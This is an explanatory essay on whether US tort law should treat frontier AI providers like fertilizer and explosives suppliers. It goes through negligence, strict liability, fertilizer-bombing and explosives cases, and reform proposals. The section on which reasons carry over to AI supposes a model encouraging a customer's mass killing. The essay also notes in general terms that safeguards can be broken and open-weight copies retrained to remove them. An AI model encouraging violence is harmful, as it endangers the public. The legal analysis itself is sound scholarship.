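# Are suppliers of dual-use chemicals and explosives a good legal analogy for frontier AI model providers?

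## What the comparison is about and the legal terms it uses

A frontier AI model provider is a company that develops one of the most capable general-purpose AI models and gives others access to it. Some customers will use such a model to commit crimes, as a few buyers have done with fertilizer and blasting supplies. If the crime is a mass killing, the victims may sue the provider, and a court will have to decide whether the company owes them anything. Judges in the United States answer new questions like this largely by comparing the defendant with defendants in earlier cases. They could compare the provider to a supplier of dual-use chemicals or explosives, which have both ordinary lawful uses and serious harmful ones, or to the publisher of a crime manual.

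A hypothetical case helps compare an AI provider with other sellers. A man buys a common chemical from a merchant, a manual from a publisher and a subscription to an AI model from its provider. All three sales are lawful, and none of the sellers knows what he is planning. He then kills many people. He is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court could award, so the survivors and the families of the dead sue all three sellers.

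### What the merchant and the provider supply

The merchant sells a precursor, a chemical with lawful uses that can also be made into an explosive or a chemical weapon. Every customer gets the same substance. After the sale, the merchant cannot control the chemical or see how it is used. It also comes without instructions for misusing it, so the buyer has to learn that elsewhere.

What the provider supplies is harder to define. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes models that learn from much of the text on the internet and then improve through further training. They can serve as chatbots, simple tools and, increasingly, agents that make plans and carry them out on a computer. A customer may use one subscription to write both a school essay and commercial software. The model writes each reply for a particular request, so two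 customers with different problems get different things. The important quantity for a lawsuit is uplift, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their chance without it.

Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's computers. Customers send requests and receive responses through a website or a software connection, but never hold the model itself. As Ramakrishnan explains, hosting lets the provider watch for suspicious requests, ask for proof of identity before opening up certain abilities, and cut a customer off. But by December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best-protected models took longer to break.

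The provider of an open-weight model posts the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), and anyone can download and run them without the provider. A person with modest technical skill can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot take the release back. Open release has benefits too, including kinds of independent safety research that are difficult with hosted access. The man in the invented case uses a hosted model through a subscription. If he had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the provider would look much more like the merchant, because it too would have handed over its product.

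### The elements of negligence

The victims' claims belong to tort law, the rules about remedies for wrongful or injurious conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for American legislators, describes it as mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. Negligence, the most general claim, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the victims must prove all five of its elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

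A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward someone. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company by default owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, with or without a contract. But courts make exceptions, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over entirely foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or hard for courts to administer. The judge decides whether a duty exists and, if there is none, can dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

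Breach means failing to do what a reasonable person or company would have done. The merchant might breach by selling a very large quantity to a stranger who can't say what it is for, and the provider might breach by releasing a model without checking whether its safeguards work. Following common practice is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the operator of a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

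Factual cause usually requires proof that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would. The victims must therefore show that the precaution the provider skipped, perhaps a refusal or a closed account, would have prevented the deaths. Showing that the deaths would not have happened in a world without AI models is not enough. If the man could have bought the same chemical from another shop, or found the same answer in a library, the victims may well fail. In limited circumstances, some courts accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

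A proximate cause is one that is legally close enough to the harm to justify liability. According to the Lewis & Clark outline, this requires that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type and that the person suing was among those at risk. Juries normally decide this unless the evidence clearly settles it. The damage element is easy to establish in a mass killing because death and injury count. Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses, so a shop that only lost a week's trade after the attack would have a much weaker claim.

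All three defendants will say that the man did the killing and that his crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends an earlier actor's responsibility. Suppose a driver carelessly hits a pedestrian and breaks his leg, and a stranger with a grudge then shoots the pedestrian. The driver is ordinarily liable for the broken leg but not for the bullet wound. Not every crime has this effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend under which misuse by a third party cuts off liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They expect AI companies to have trouble arguing that misuse was unforeseeable, since many publicly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. They also warn that foreseeability is pliable, and that a court that thinks liability unfair may simply call the injury unforeseeable.

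### Claims that do not rest on carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm it caused, however much care it took. For example, a firm that blasts rock is liable when a fragment goes through a neighbor's roof, even if the firm took every precaution. Strict liability applies because blasting is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that is uncommon and remains highly risky even when done with care.

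Products liability is the set of rules that make sellers liable for injuries from defective products. A family hurt by a new heater with a cracked gas valve can recover damages from the shop that sold it without proving that the shop was careless. This claim is hard to make in the invented case because the chemical is exactly what the label says and has no defect. A claim against the provider faces a further difficulty because it requires a product, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

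Aiding and abetting means knowingly and substantially helping another person commit a wrong. Someone who drives a robber to the bank, aware of the plan, is also liable for the robbery. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether social media companies were liable in this way for a terrorist attack on a nightclub. The claim was brought under a federal anti-terrorism statute, but the Court interpreted the phrase "aids and abets" according to its meaning in judge-made law, so the opinion is relevant beyond terrorism cases. In the invented case, an aiding-and-abetting claim is weak against all three sellers because none of them knew of the plan.

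### How courts reason from older cases

When a court resolves a disputed point of law, its decision becomes a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates two uses of a precedent. If the facts of a new case fall within the earlier ruling, a lower court must either follow the ruling or distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies another result without implying that the earlier case was wrongly decided. If the facts fall outside the ruling, a lawyer can still offer the earlier case as an analogy. Analogies range from close to remote, and a judge weighs them along with other reasons but is not bound by them.

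How far a ruling extends is open to argument. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable. Its ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure when carelessly made. The same question arises for the decisions in which federal appeals courts rejected claims against fertilizer makers after two American bombings. Those decisions could cover only fertilizer or, at their broadest, any useful thing that a criminal might misuse. They would apply directly to an AI model, rather than just by analogy, only if they were read in some such broad way.

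Resemblance alone proves little, because what a thing resembles depends on the issue. Knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if it is cutlery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely shared view that an analogy's force comes from the justification for the earlier decision. The earlier case supports the same result only if that justification also applies to the new facts, however alike the two situations look. A later court may also decline to extend a decision if it finds the reasons unpersuasive.

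*MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916) illustrates this method. A car collapsed because a wheel had spokes of defective wood, and the owner sued Buick, the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, began with an older case in which a seller had falsely labeled a poison, a druggist had resold it, and the druggist's customer had recovered damages from the original seller. Buick argued that the rule from that case covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo looked instead to the reason for the rule, which was that the seller must take care because he can foresee that a mislabeled poison is likely to hurt whoever gets it. Courts had already extended the rule to a scaffold and a coffee urn for the same reason, and Cardozo's court extended it to a car with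 a defective wheel. The chief judge dissented, objecting that the ruling went further than any the court had yet approved, and a federal court had already refused to apply the poison rule to automobiles.

The duty in *MacPherson* depended on danger from a thing "negligently made", and the danger had to be probable, since almost anything can be dangerous if defective. In the invented case, the merchant's chemical is well made, and the danger comes from what the buyer intends to do with it. A lawyer who cites *MacPherson* against the merchant or the provider therefore needs some further reason why a seller should guard against its own customer.

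### Where the comparison could break, and why it matters

The reasoning in the chemical cases might not apply to AI models because the provider differs from the merchant in four ways. First, a model supplies information rather than a material, and information may contribute to an attack in a different way and may have constitutional protection as speech. Second, a model can fit its help to one customer's plan, while the merchant sells the same goods to everyone. Third, the provider of a hosted model runs a continuing service that it can monitor and stop, but the merchant's part ends with a single sale. Fourth, an AI model might help someone cause far more deaths than one purchase of a common chemical could, and the damages might exceed anything the provider could pay.

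Information and tailored help also matter in the rival comparison, which likens AI providers to publishers. It draws on *Rice v. Paladin*, a 1997 decision that let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power law, under which operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They would apply the same principle to AI companies, though they acknowledge that commentators disagree about how closely AI liability should follow such analogies.

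A statute that settled who pays would make much of this argument unnecessary, but few come close. Those Ramakrishnan lists deal mostly with other problems. A California law stops defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Frontier safety laws in California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them settles whether a provider must compensate the victims of a customer's mass killing. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. No general immunity settles the question either. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentary on American law, notes that Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover software in general.

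That leaves judge-made law, and little of it is on point. When the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, announced its project on AI and physical harm in 2024, it found too few decisions to summarize. In *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, it instead aims to set out principles that courts can use where no legislation applies. For now, Ramakrishnan writes, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers, and it gives judges wide latitude in deciding duty and proximate cause. A judge who accepts the analogy to a fertilizer maker may dismiss the victims' suit at the outset, while one who rejects it may send the same facts to a jury. Because each state has its own tort law, courts in different states could reach different outcomes.

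## The view that AI providers are like fertilizer makers and should not pay for customers' crimes

An AI provider asking a judge to dismiss a suit by victims of a customer's crime can cite two federal appeals decisions. In 1998 the Tenth Circuit rejected claims against the company that allegedly made the fertilizer in the Oklahoma City bomb. In 1999 the Third Circuit rejected claims against three companies whose products allegedly went into the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. Both cases ended before trial on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy.

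### Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives

The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people on April 19, 1995. Some of the people it injured sued ICI Explosives, a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, which is used in both farming and mining. They alleged that ICI had labeled an explosives-grade product as fertilizer. The product then went through a distributor to a farm cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, where one of the bombers supposedly bought it under a false name. The plaintiffs also argued that, even if the label was accurate, ICI should have mixed in a known additive that prevents detonation or should not have sold the product as fertilizer.

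To support their claim about what ICI knew, they pointed to a symposium that a fertilizer trade association held in the early 1970s. Two employees of ICI or its corporate group served as chair and moderator. One speaker allegedly asked how far malicious people could make big explosions from ordinary fertilizer, and said that someone could drive a truckload of it into a town.

In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.*, the trial judge, Russell (1996), accepted these factual allegations for the purpose of the motion but still dismissed the case. He began with causation. Oklahoma courts call a superseding cause a "supervening" one, and a later act qualifies only if it is independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable.

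An act is independent in this sense if the defendant's conduct did not invite it and would not ordinarily lead to it. The plaintiffs said that selling such a suitable material invited bombings. Russell answered that its availability may have made the bombing easier but did not induce anyone to plan one. The adequacy condition looks harder to satisfy, since the bombers needed material for a bomb, but Russell followed an earlier case in which a worker had stolen acid from his employer and used it as a weapon. Under that precedent, a crime can be adequate by itself even if the defendant's product made it possible.

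Russell conceded that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to support an inference that ICI could foresee criminals somewhere in the United States trying to make a bomb from ammonium nitrate, but he held that this was not the level of foreseeability the law required. He reasoned that the product was labeled as fertilizer, sold by a rural cooperative, and typically bought by farmers, so nothing suggested that terrorists would typically buy it to make weapons. The result is odd because the false label was part of the plaintiffs' case against ICI, yet Russell treated it as a reason ICI could not have expected the crime. He wrote that the company would have had more reason to worry if it had sold the same material, labeled as explosive grade, around New York City or Washington.

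Russell also found that ICI owed the victims no duty. People generally have no duty to anticipate and prevent another person's crime, but Oklahoma recognized two exceptions. The first covers special relationships, such as that between an innkeeper and a guest, and ICI had no such relationship with the people in the building. The second covers a defendant whose own act exposes someone to a "recognizable high degree of risk" from a third person's misconduct. Russell thought the risk from selling fertilizer through a farm cooperative was so slight that a reasonable company would disregard it. He added that ICI had no reason to know of the bombers' intentions or of criminal tendencies among the cooperative's customers.

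To avoid these problems, the plaintiffs alleged that ICI had violated federal and Kansas explosives laws, which required permits and sales records. Russell concluded that Congress had chosen not to regulate ammonium nitrate sold on its own. At a hearing on the bill, an official had confirmed that a farmer could buy the ingredients separately and blow up a tree stump without a permit.

The Tenth Circuit affirmed. According to Lexplug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, a case summary for law students, the court found the bombing unforeseeable because very few terrorists had succeeded with ammonium nitrate before and only a small number of people could carry out such a complex crime. The negligence claims, including those based on violations of statutes, therefore failed for lack of proximate cause. If other courts follow that reasoning, an AI provider that broke one of the new frontier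 safety laws could still avoid paying damages to the victims of a killer who used its model.

The products liability claim failed because, as Lexplug reports, the plaintiffs had not alleged that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Under Oklahoma law, a product is defective only if it is more dangerous than its ordinary consumer would expect, so a safer formula did not make the existing one defective. The plaintiffs had also claimed strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, but they did not develop the argument enough on appeal for the court to decide it.

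The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a pro-business legal group, had filed a brief supporting this outcome. WLF's account of the case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997), states that manufacturers are not liable "under most circumstances" when a criminal uses their products to injure others, so even a group campaigning for the rule allowed for exceptions.

### Port Authority v. Arcadian

The World Trade Center bomb killed six people on February 26, 1993. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued three companies that had allegedly made or sold the ammonium nitrate and urea in the bomb. Both products were ordinary fertilizer pellets. By the Port Authority's own account, they were not explosive until the terrorists combined them with other substances.

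The Port Authority's case centered on a safeguard the companies had left out. In 1968 an inventor patented a way to make ammonium nitrate fertilizer non-detonable, at what the complaint called a nominal extra cost. One stated purpose was to deter bombers. After the patent entered the public domain in 1985, any manufacturer could use the process without paying royalties. When anti-war protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate, legislators in several states proposed requiring such treatment. The complaint alleged that fertilizer makers had helped defeat the bills. Britain and Ireland had regulated the formula after bombings there, and Peru had banned sales of both fertilizers in 1992.

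The complaint's three counts alleged that the companies were negligent in selling untreated fertilizer, that the fertilizer was defective, and that the companies should have told their distributors to confirm that buyers had lawful purposes. Roth (1999), writing for the Third Circuit in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, upheld the dismissal of all three. The court did not need to choose between New Jersey and New York law, because it thought the claims failed under both.

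Roth gave two reasons why the companies owed no duty. First, the maker of a raw material or component that is not itself dangerous has no duty to stop a buyer from making something dangerous with it. New Jersey's highest court had applied this rule to the maker of a tank used in a coffee decaffeination system, even though the maker knew that the finished system would need safety devices. Second, manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal misuse that is entirely foreign to a product's purpose. The defect claim failed for the same reasons, since nobody alleged that the pellets were unsafe as fertilizer, and the danger came from what the terrorists did to them afterward.

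New Jersey does hold manufacturers responsible for some misuse, provided it was "objectively foreseeable". That standard depends on what a reasonable company would have anticipated from its industry's general experience, not on what a particular manufacturer foresaw. Evidence that these companies knew of earlier fertilizer bombs therefore did not help the Port Authority, because it tended to show only "subjective" foreseeability. The industry's experience consisted of an accidental explosion some fifty years earlier, one domestic attack almost thirty years earlier and scattered incidents abroad. Roth agreed with the trial judge that no reasonable jury could think this made the bombing more than "a remote or theoretical possibility". Roth also wrote that duty is ultimately a question of fairness and public policy, and that any expansion of it should come from the legislature.

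Foreseeability mattered even less under New York law. Roth relied on a case in which a poisoner put cyanide into Tylenol capsules and returned them to the store shelf. Someone had tampered with the same product in the same way four years earlier, yet the court found that the manufacturer had no duty to design its product to frustrate criminals. Another court had held that an ammunition maker owed no duty to prevent criminal misuse, even if the misuse was foreseeable.

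Roth found *Gaines-Tabb* persuasive on proximate cause and held that the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation. The claim that the manufacturers should have warned distributors failed because no court had recognized such a duty, and because the terrorists were so determined that a warning might not have stopped them.

According to a footnote in the opinion, the trial judge said during oral argument, "I can't believe a jury not bringing recovery on the facts of this case." Roth explained that the trial judge was only speculating about what a jury would do and did not mean that the claim had a legal basis. But if the trial judge was right about juries, the manufacturers avoided a very large award because judges decided duty and proximate cause themselves.

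The third member of the panel, a visiting trial judge named Hoeveler, agreed with the result but warned that the value of both decisions as precedent rests largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the unforeseeability of the crime. He wrote that experience, together with a failure to use available safeguards, might in time create new duties for manufacturers. This seems right about *Gaines-Tabb*, but it understates the value of *Arcadian* as precedent, because the rule about raw materials and the New York cases would still apply there even if the bombing were found to be foreseeable.

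### Which reasons carry over to AI models

The argument that the criminal chose to commit the crime is the easiest to apply to AI providers. A man who uses an AI model to plan a massacre has decided to kill, and the provider can say, as ICI did, that the deaths resulted from his intent. But victims could appeal to Russell's test of independence, which depends on whether the defendant's conduct invited the crime. If the model had encouraged the man, the provider would find it harder to argue that the crime was independent of its product.

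Providers can also argue that they sell something lawful and useful. Most customers want help with essays or software, and a model that does these jobs well is fit for its intended purpose, much as fertilizer is. But Roth based that point on products liability law. If a judge treats the model as a service rather than a product, part of *Arcadian* no longer applies directly, and the provider must rely more on the general discussions of fairness and proximate cause.

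The rarity of earlier attacks is a weaker reason because it no longer applies once more attacks occur. Both courts looked at the record at the time of the bombings. A company that sold untreated fertilizer after Oklahoma City would have had more difficulty arguing that another truck bombing was a remote possibility. Similarly, the first provider sued over an AI-assisted mass killing may benefit from having few earlier cases on record, but later providers may not.

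Finally, a mass killer usually still has a lot of work to do after a purchase. The bombers had to combine the fertilizer with other things, build a device and deliver it. A person with an AI model likewise has to obtain materials and act on what he has read. The Tenth Circuit relied on this difficulty when it noted how few people could manage such a crime. The argument is weaker for AI, because victims would complain that the model helped someone who otherwise lacked the skill. A provider can rely less on capable attackers being rare if its model makes more people capable.

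The raw-material rule has limits too. According to Roth, New Jersey's highest court drew on a draft under which a component maker can be liable if the component is defective or if the maker "substantially participated" in designing the final product. A fertilizer company plainly takes no part in designing a bomb, but it is much less clear whether an AI provider takes part in an attack when its model works on one customer's plan. Roth also pointed out that the fertilizer companies had no control over their product after the sale, whereas a provider keeps some control over a model it hosts.

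### The platform argument

People who oppose liability for AI developers rarely start by comparing AI models to fertilizer. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares them to platform technologies such as telephones and electricity. Criminals use both, but hardly anyone thinks a telephone company should compensate a kidnapper's victims because he made the ransom demand by phone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, makes a similar comparison to web browsers and calculators. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, would limit liability to specific applications of AI and exempt the developer of the underlying technology.

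These arguments rest on the same idea as the rule about raw materials, that a general-purpose product becomes dangerous only when someone puts it to a dangerous use, so the law should hold the user responsible. They also include a practical concern that is stronger for a platform than for fertilizer. A company whose product has countless uses cannot examine each one, and if it had to pay for the worst of them, it might restrict the product for everybody. Roth similarly worried about exposing manufacturers to endless liability for bizarre misuses.

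Ng's distinction works best when one company develops the model and another sells the application. Suppose a hospital software firm builds a dosing tool on another company's model, and the tool gives a patient the wrong dose. The firm is the natural defendant because it chose the use and either tested the tool or failed to. But the man in the invented case subscribed to the provider's own service. The provider sold him a finished application as well as the underlying model, so it might still be liable under a rule that limits liability to applications.

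Telephones and calculators are also examples that favor the provider, because neither is likely to give a would-be killer knowledge he lacks. A telephone company carries words that callers choose, and a calculator performs a sum its user has set up. Howard's comparison fits well when a model does similarly routine work, such as tidying a spreadsheet, but poorly when the model solved a problem that had been holding the killer back, which is when victims are most likely to sue. The platform argument therefore needs support from the other reasons in the fertilizer cases, especially the claim that the provider could not have foreseen the crime.

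### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting AI developers from tort liability when users misuse their systems, provided the developers are certified as meeting a heightened standard of care. A legislature would allow private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, to certify developers, who could choose whether to take part.

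Government could authorize any number of these bodies, which would compete on factors such as cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. This competition could reward the most lenient certifier, but Ball says the plan includes safeguards against that. Oversight would cover the whole company, including its internal practices, because models change too fast for rules written for individual models. The plan covers software but not physical systems such as self-driving cars. It would not shield developers from civil rights or consumer protection law unless lawmakers extended both the oversight and the legal protection to those areas.

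Ball lists safeguards that frontier governance might promote, including resistance to attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for national security testing before release. He writes that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for such tasks. His proposal therefore differs from the bare platform argument, since few people expect a power company to look for criminals among its customers. He also admits that developers of open-weight models often cannot guarantee these safeguards, and says it is unclear how to solve this problem.

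The bargain makes sense only if providers face a real risk of losing in court. If judges were sure to extend *Gaines-Tabb* and *Arcadian* to AI, a developer would already have most of the protection Ball offers and would gain little by submitting to certification. Ball also discusses the shortcomings of lawsuits as a way to govern AI, and his proposal is better understood as a replacement for them than as a description of current law.

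The exchange has an obvious drawback for victims. The plan is mainly meant to address the gravest harms, including physical injury, so its protection would presumably cover a mass killing. Victims could then sue only a judgment-proof killer, unless someone else had also contributed to the attack. They would have to rely on certification to prevent the attack. Ball's version of the view is still easier to defend because he would ask providers for something in return, whereas the fertilizer companies won dismissal without having to show that they had taken any precautions.

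### Whether providers can call a mass killing unforeseeable

The fertilizer makers could say with some plausibility that nobody expected these attacks. AI developers will find that harder, as van der Merwe and colleagues expected. Leading companies publish safety frameworks that name the misuse they most fear, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and report their tests of new models for such abilities. Even Ball, who wants to protect developers from misuse claims, writes that the potential for misuse is "high". A victims' lawyer would put all of this in the complaint, as the Port Authority's lawyers did with the patent and the foreign bans.

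The provider's best reply is that general awareness of a risk is not notice of a particular crime, and *Gaines-Tabb* strongly supports it. The plaintiffs alleged that, about two decades before a truck bomb destroyed the Murrah Building, people from ICI's corporate group had attended a talk about a truckload of fertilizer in a town. Russell still found the bombing legally unforeseeable. He quoted an influential summary of tort law, under which a person may ordinarily assume that others will obey the criminal law. On that view, a published report that a model might help some unknown person build a weapon does not show the provider which of its many customers is planning to do so.

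The disagreement is about how specific the foresight must be. In ordinary negligence cases, a defendant needs to foresee only harm of the same general type, and AI developers' own warnings come close to proving that they foresaw it. Russell required more because a deliberate crime came between the sale and the deaths. He asked how likely the product was to end up with terrorists, given who usually bought it and where. An AI provider can point out that only a tiny share of its customers are dangerous. But if it sells subscriptions to almost anyone with a payment card, it has no equivalent of the farm cooperative in Kansas. It may also have tested its model for the same misuse that occurred.

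*Arcadian* gives providers another, less secure argument. If a company's own knowledge shows only subjective foreseeability, its safety reports might be irrelevant in New Jersey. However, the objective standard considers the whole industry, and a warning that competing developers also publish no longer looks like one company's concern. A provider could answer that forecasts are not "experience", and that Roth counted actual explosions and attacks. Her opinion does not settle whether forecasts count, because the Port Authority relied on past incidents, which the court thought too few.

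Using the warnings as evidence could also discourage companies from looking for dangers or writing about them. This worry is reasonable, but the objective standard reduces it, because a company would gain little by staying silent if the rest of its industry had already described the risk. The new state laws also require companies to have safety frameworks.

None of this helps a provider that had notice of the particular crime. If its staff had read the man's messages and understood his plan, the provider would lose its main reply from *Gaines-Tabb*. Without such notice, the importance of the warnings will vary by state. In Oklahoma, a crime cannot be a supervening cause if it was reasonably foreseeable, so a judge who took the warnings seriously might let the case go to a jury. In New York, if Roth read the state's law correctly and a court treats the model as a product, the provider could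 win even if it admitted that it foresaw the misuse.

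## The view that dangerous AI capabilities are like explosives and call for strict liability

The fertilizer makers won because judges saw fertilizer as an ordinary product that criminals had misused. But courts in many states hold companies that store explosives liable for an explosion even if they took every reasonable precaution. Alaska's highest court held two companies liable after thieves blew up the explosives they were storing. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would therefore rather compare the provider to a company that stores explosives than to a fertilizer maker. The Tenth Circuit left the question of strict liability open in *Gaines-Tabb*.

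### Two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

The American Law Institute publishes its summaries of judge-made law as Restatements. The first Restatement of Torts, from 1938, imposed strict liability for any "ultrahazardous" activity, meaning an uncommon one that carried a risk of serious harm even with the utmost care. Its commentary placed the storage of explosives in that class outright. The Second Restatement, in a volume of 1977, gave up this automatic treatment. Under its section 520, a judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors:

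- how high the risk of some harm to people or property is
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is unsuited to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A plaintiff need not win on all six factors, but winning on only one may not be enough. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reports that most courts use this version and first ask whether reasonable care would remove the danger, because ordinary negligence law can deal with the danger if it would. She quotes a 1990 opinion by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who called abnormal danger a property "not of substances, but of activities." In that case, a toxic chemical had leaked from a railroad car, and Posner refused to hold the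 manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak. A plaintiff therefore cannot win a strict liability claim just by showing that a chemical, or an AI model, is dangerous.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement is shorter and stricter. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan points out that common usage, previously one of six factors, is now an absolute bar. The reasonable-care requirement also creates a problem for crime victims, because a murderer is not taking reasonable care, and a provider can argue that its model would pose little risk if every customer did.

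### Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund

Early on December 7, 1973, an explosives storehouse blew up in the suburbs north of Anchorage. It held about 80,000 pounds of explosives and stood on federal land reserved for storing them, roughly 0.7 miles from the nearest building with any other use. The blast damaged homes within two miles and some farther away. Four young men had broken in and set off the explosives, apparently to hide a theft they had committed there a day or two earlier. The lawsuit over the property damage named du Pont, which leased the storehouse, and Yukon Equipment, which ran it.

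In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies liable without finding that either had been careless. The companies had argued that a court must first weigh the six factors, and that storing explosives on land set aside for them was a normal use of the place. The court was inclined to think the storage abnormally dangerous even under that test. It considered only the suitability of the place debatable, partly because the area had become more crowded since the government chose the site. But the majority declined to apply the test to explosives, because it thought weighing degrees of risk and care was too much like negligence, and because more than a century of decisions had already settled the question. One justice preferred the six factors and reached the same result.

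The companies also blamed the thieves. Alaska treats a later act as a superseding cause only if, looking back, it seems highly extraordinary that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their stores at least six times before, mostly to steal explosives. Storing explosives there also created a particular risk, an explosion at the site, which is what happened. The court added that requiring the companies to foresee the "precise details" of the intervening cause would defeat the purpose of strict liability.

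This approach is much more generous to victims than Russell's in *Gaines-Tabb*. A provider sued under the Alaska approach would gain little by arguing that it knew of misuse in general but not of the specific plan. But the victims would first have to show that strict liability applies to AI, and they could not skip the six factors as the majority did for explosives. The Supreme Court of Alaska accepted that the six factors may be necessary for "unique hazards", and there is no century of case law on AI models as there is on explosives.

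### The arguments for extending the rule to AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, the owner must pay even if the fence was well built. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that AI developers should likewise pay for the harm they cause.

Weil's economic argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is that a developer takes the revenue from a model while strangers bear part of the risk, including the risk that terrorists use it to build a biological weapon. He argues that making the developer pay for the harm gives it a reason to look for safety measures that nobody has yet invented. Negligence requires only established precautions, and no one yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He also thinks courts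 would find strict liability easier to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil illustrates the limits of negligence with a driver who hits a pedestrian. Courts do not ask whether the trip was valuable enough to justify the danger to pedestrians. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether some off-the-shelf technique would have prevented the injury, but not whether the company should have released the model at all.

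Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find that engaging in an activity at all is negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That answers Weil's claim as a matter of doctrine, but the example is extreme. A general-purpose model has many good uses, and a jury may be reluctant to call its release unreasonable when the company took every known precaution.

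Weil does not expect judges to adopt his view on their own. He told The Cognitive Revolution that existing doctrine points toward strict liability if one accepts his account of the risks, but that most judges would find it weird to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous. He favors legislation, partly because companies need to expect liability before they make their decisions. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, unless a user or intermediary intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. Those bills would not help the victims in the invented case, because the man intended to kill.

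Henson applies the six factors to a less dramatic system, an algorithm that helps hospitals choose which patients receive extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Black patients had historically spent less on care, so the algorithm passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. The manufacturer and outside researchers tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as a risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and concludes that using the tool may be abnormally dangerous.

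A court could draw the opposite lesson, since one design change removed most of the problem. The example also involves no criminal. The activity Henson describes is physicians' use of the tool, which makes the hospital a more natural defendant than the developer. Her comparison with nuclear power is closer to the present question. She writes that the creators in both fields acknowledge a potentially enormous capacity for harm that is not fully understood. She does not want strict liability for every AI injury. In AI cases, she would drop two of the six factors, common usage and suitability of the place.

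A legislature could bypass these tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill and likens frontier AI development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. Developers would be strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers companies that train or control general-purpose models above a very high computing-power threshold. A developer that released a model's weights (its trained parameters) would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving modified copies.

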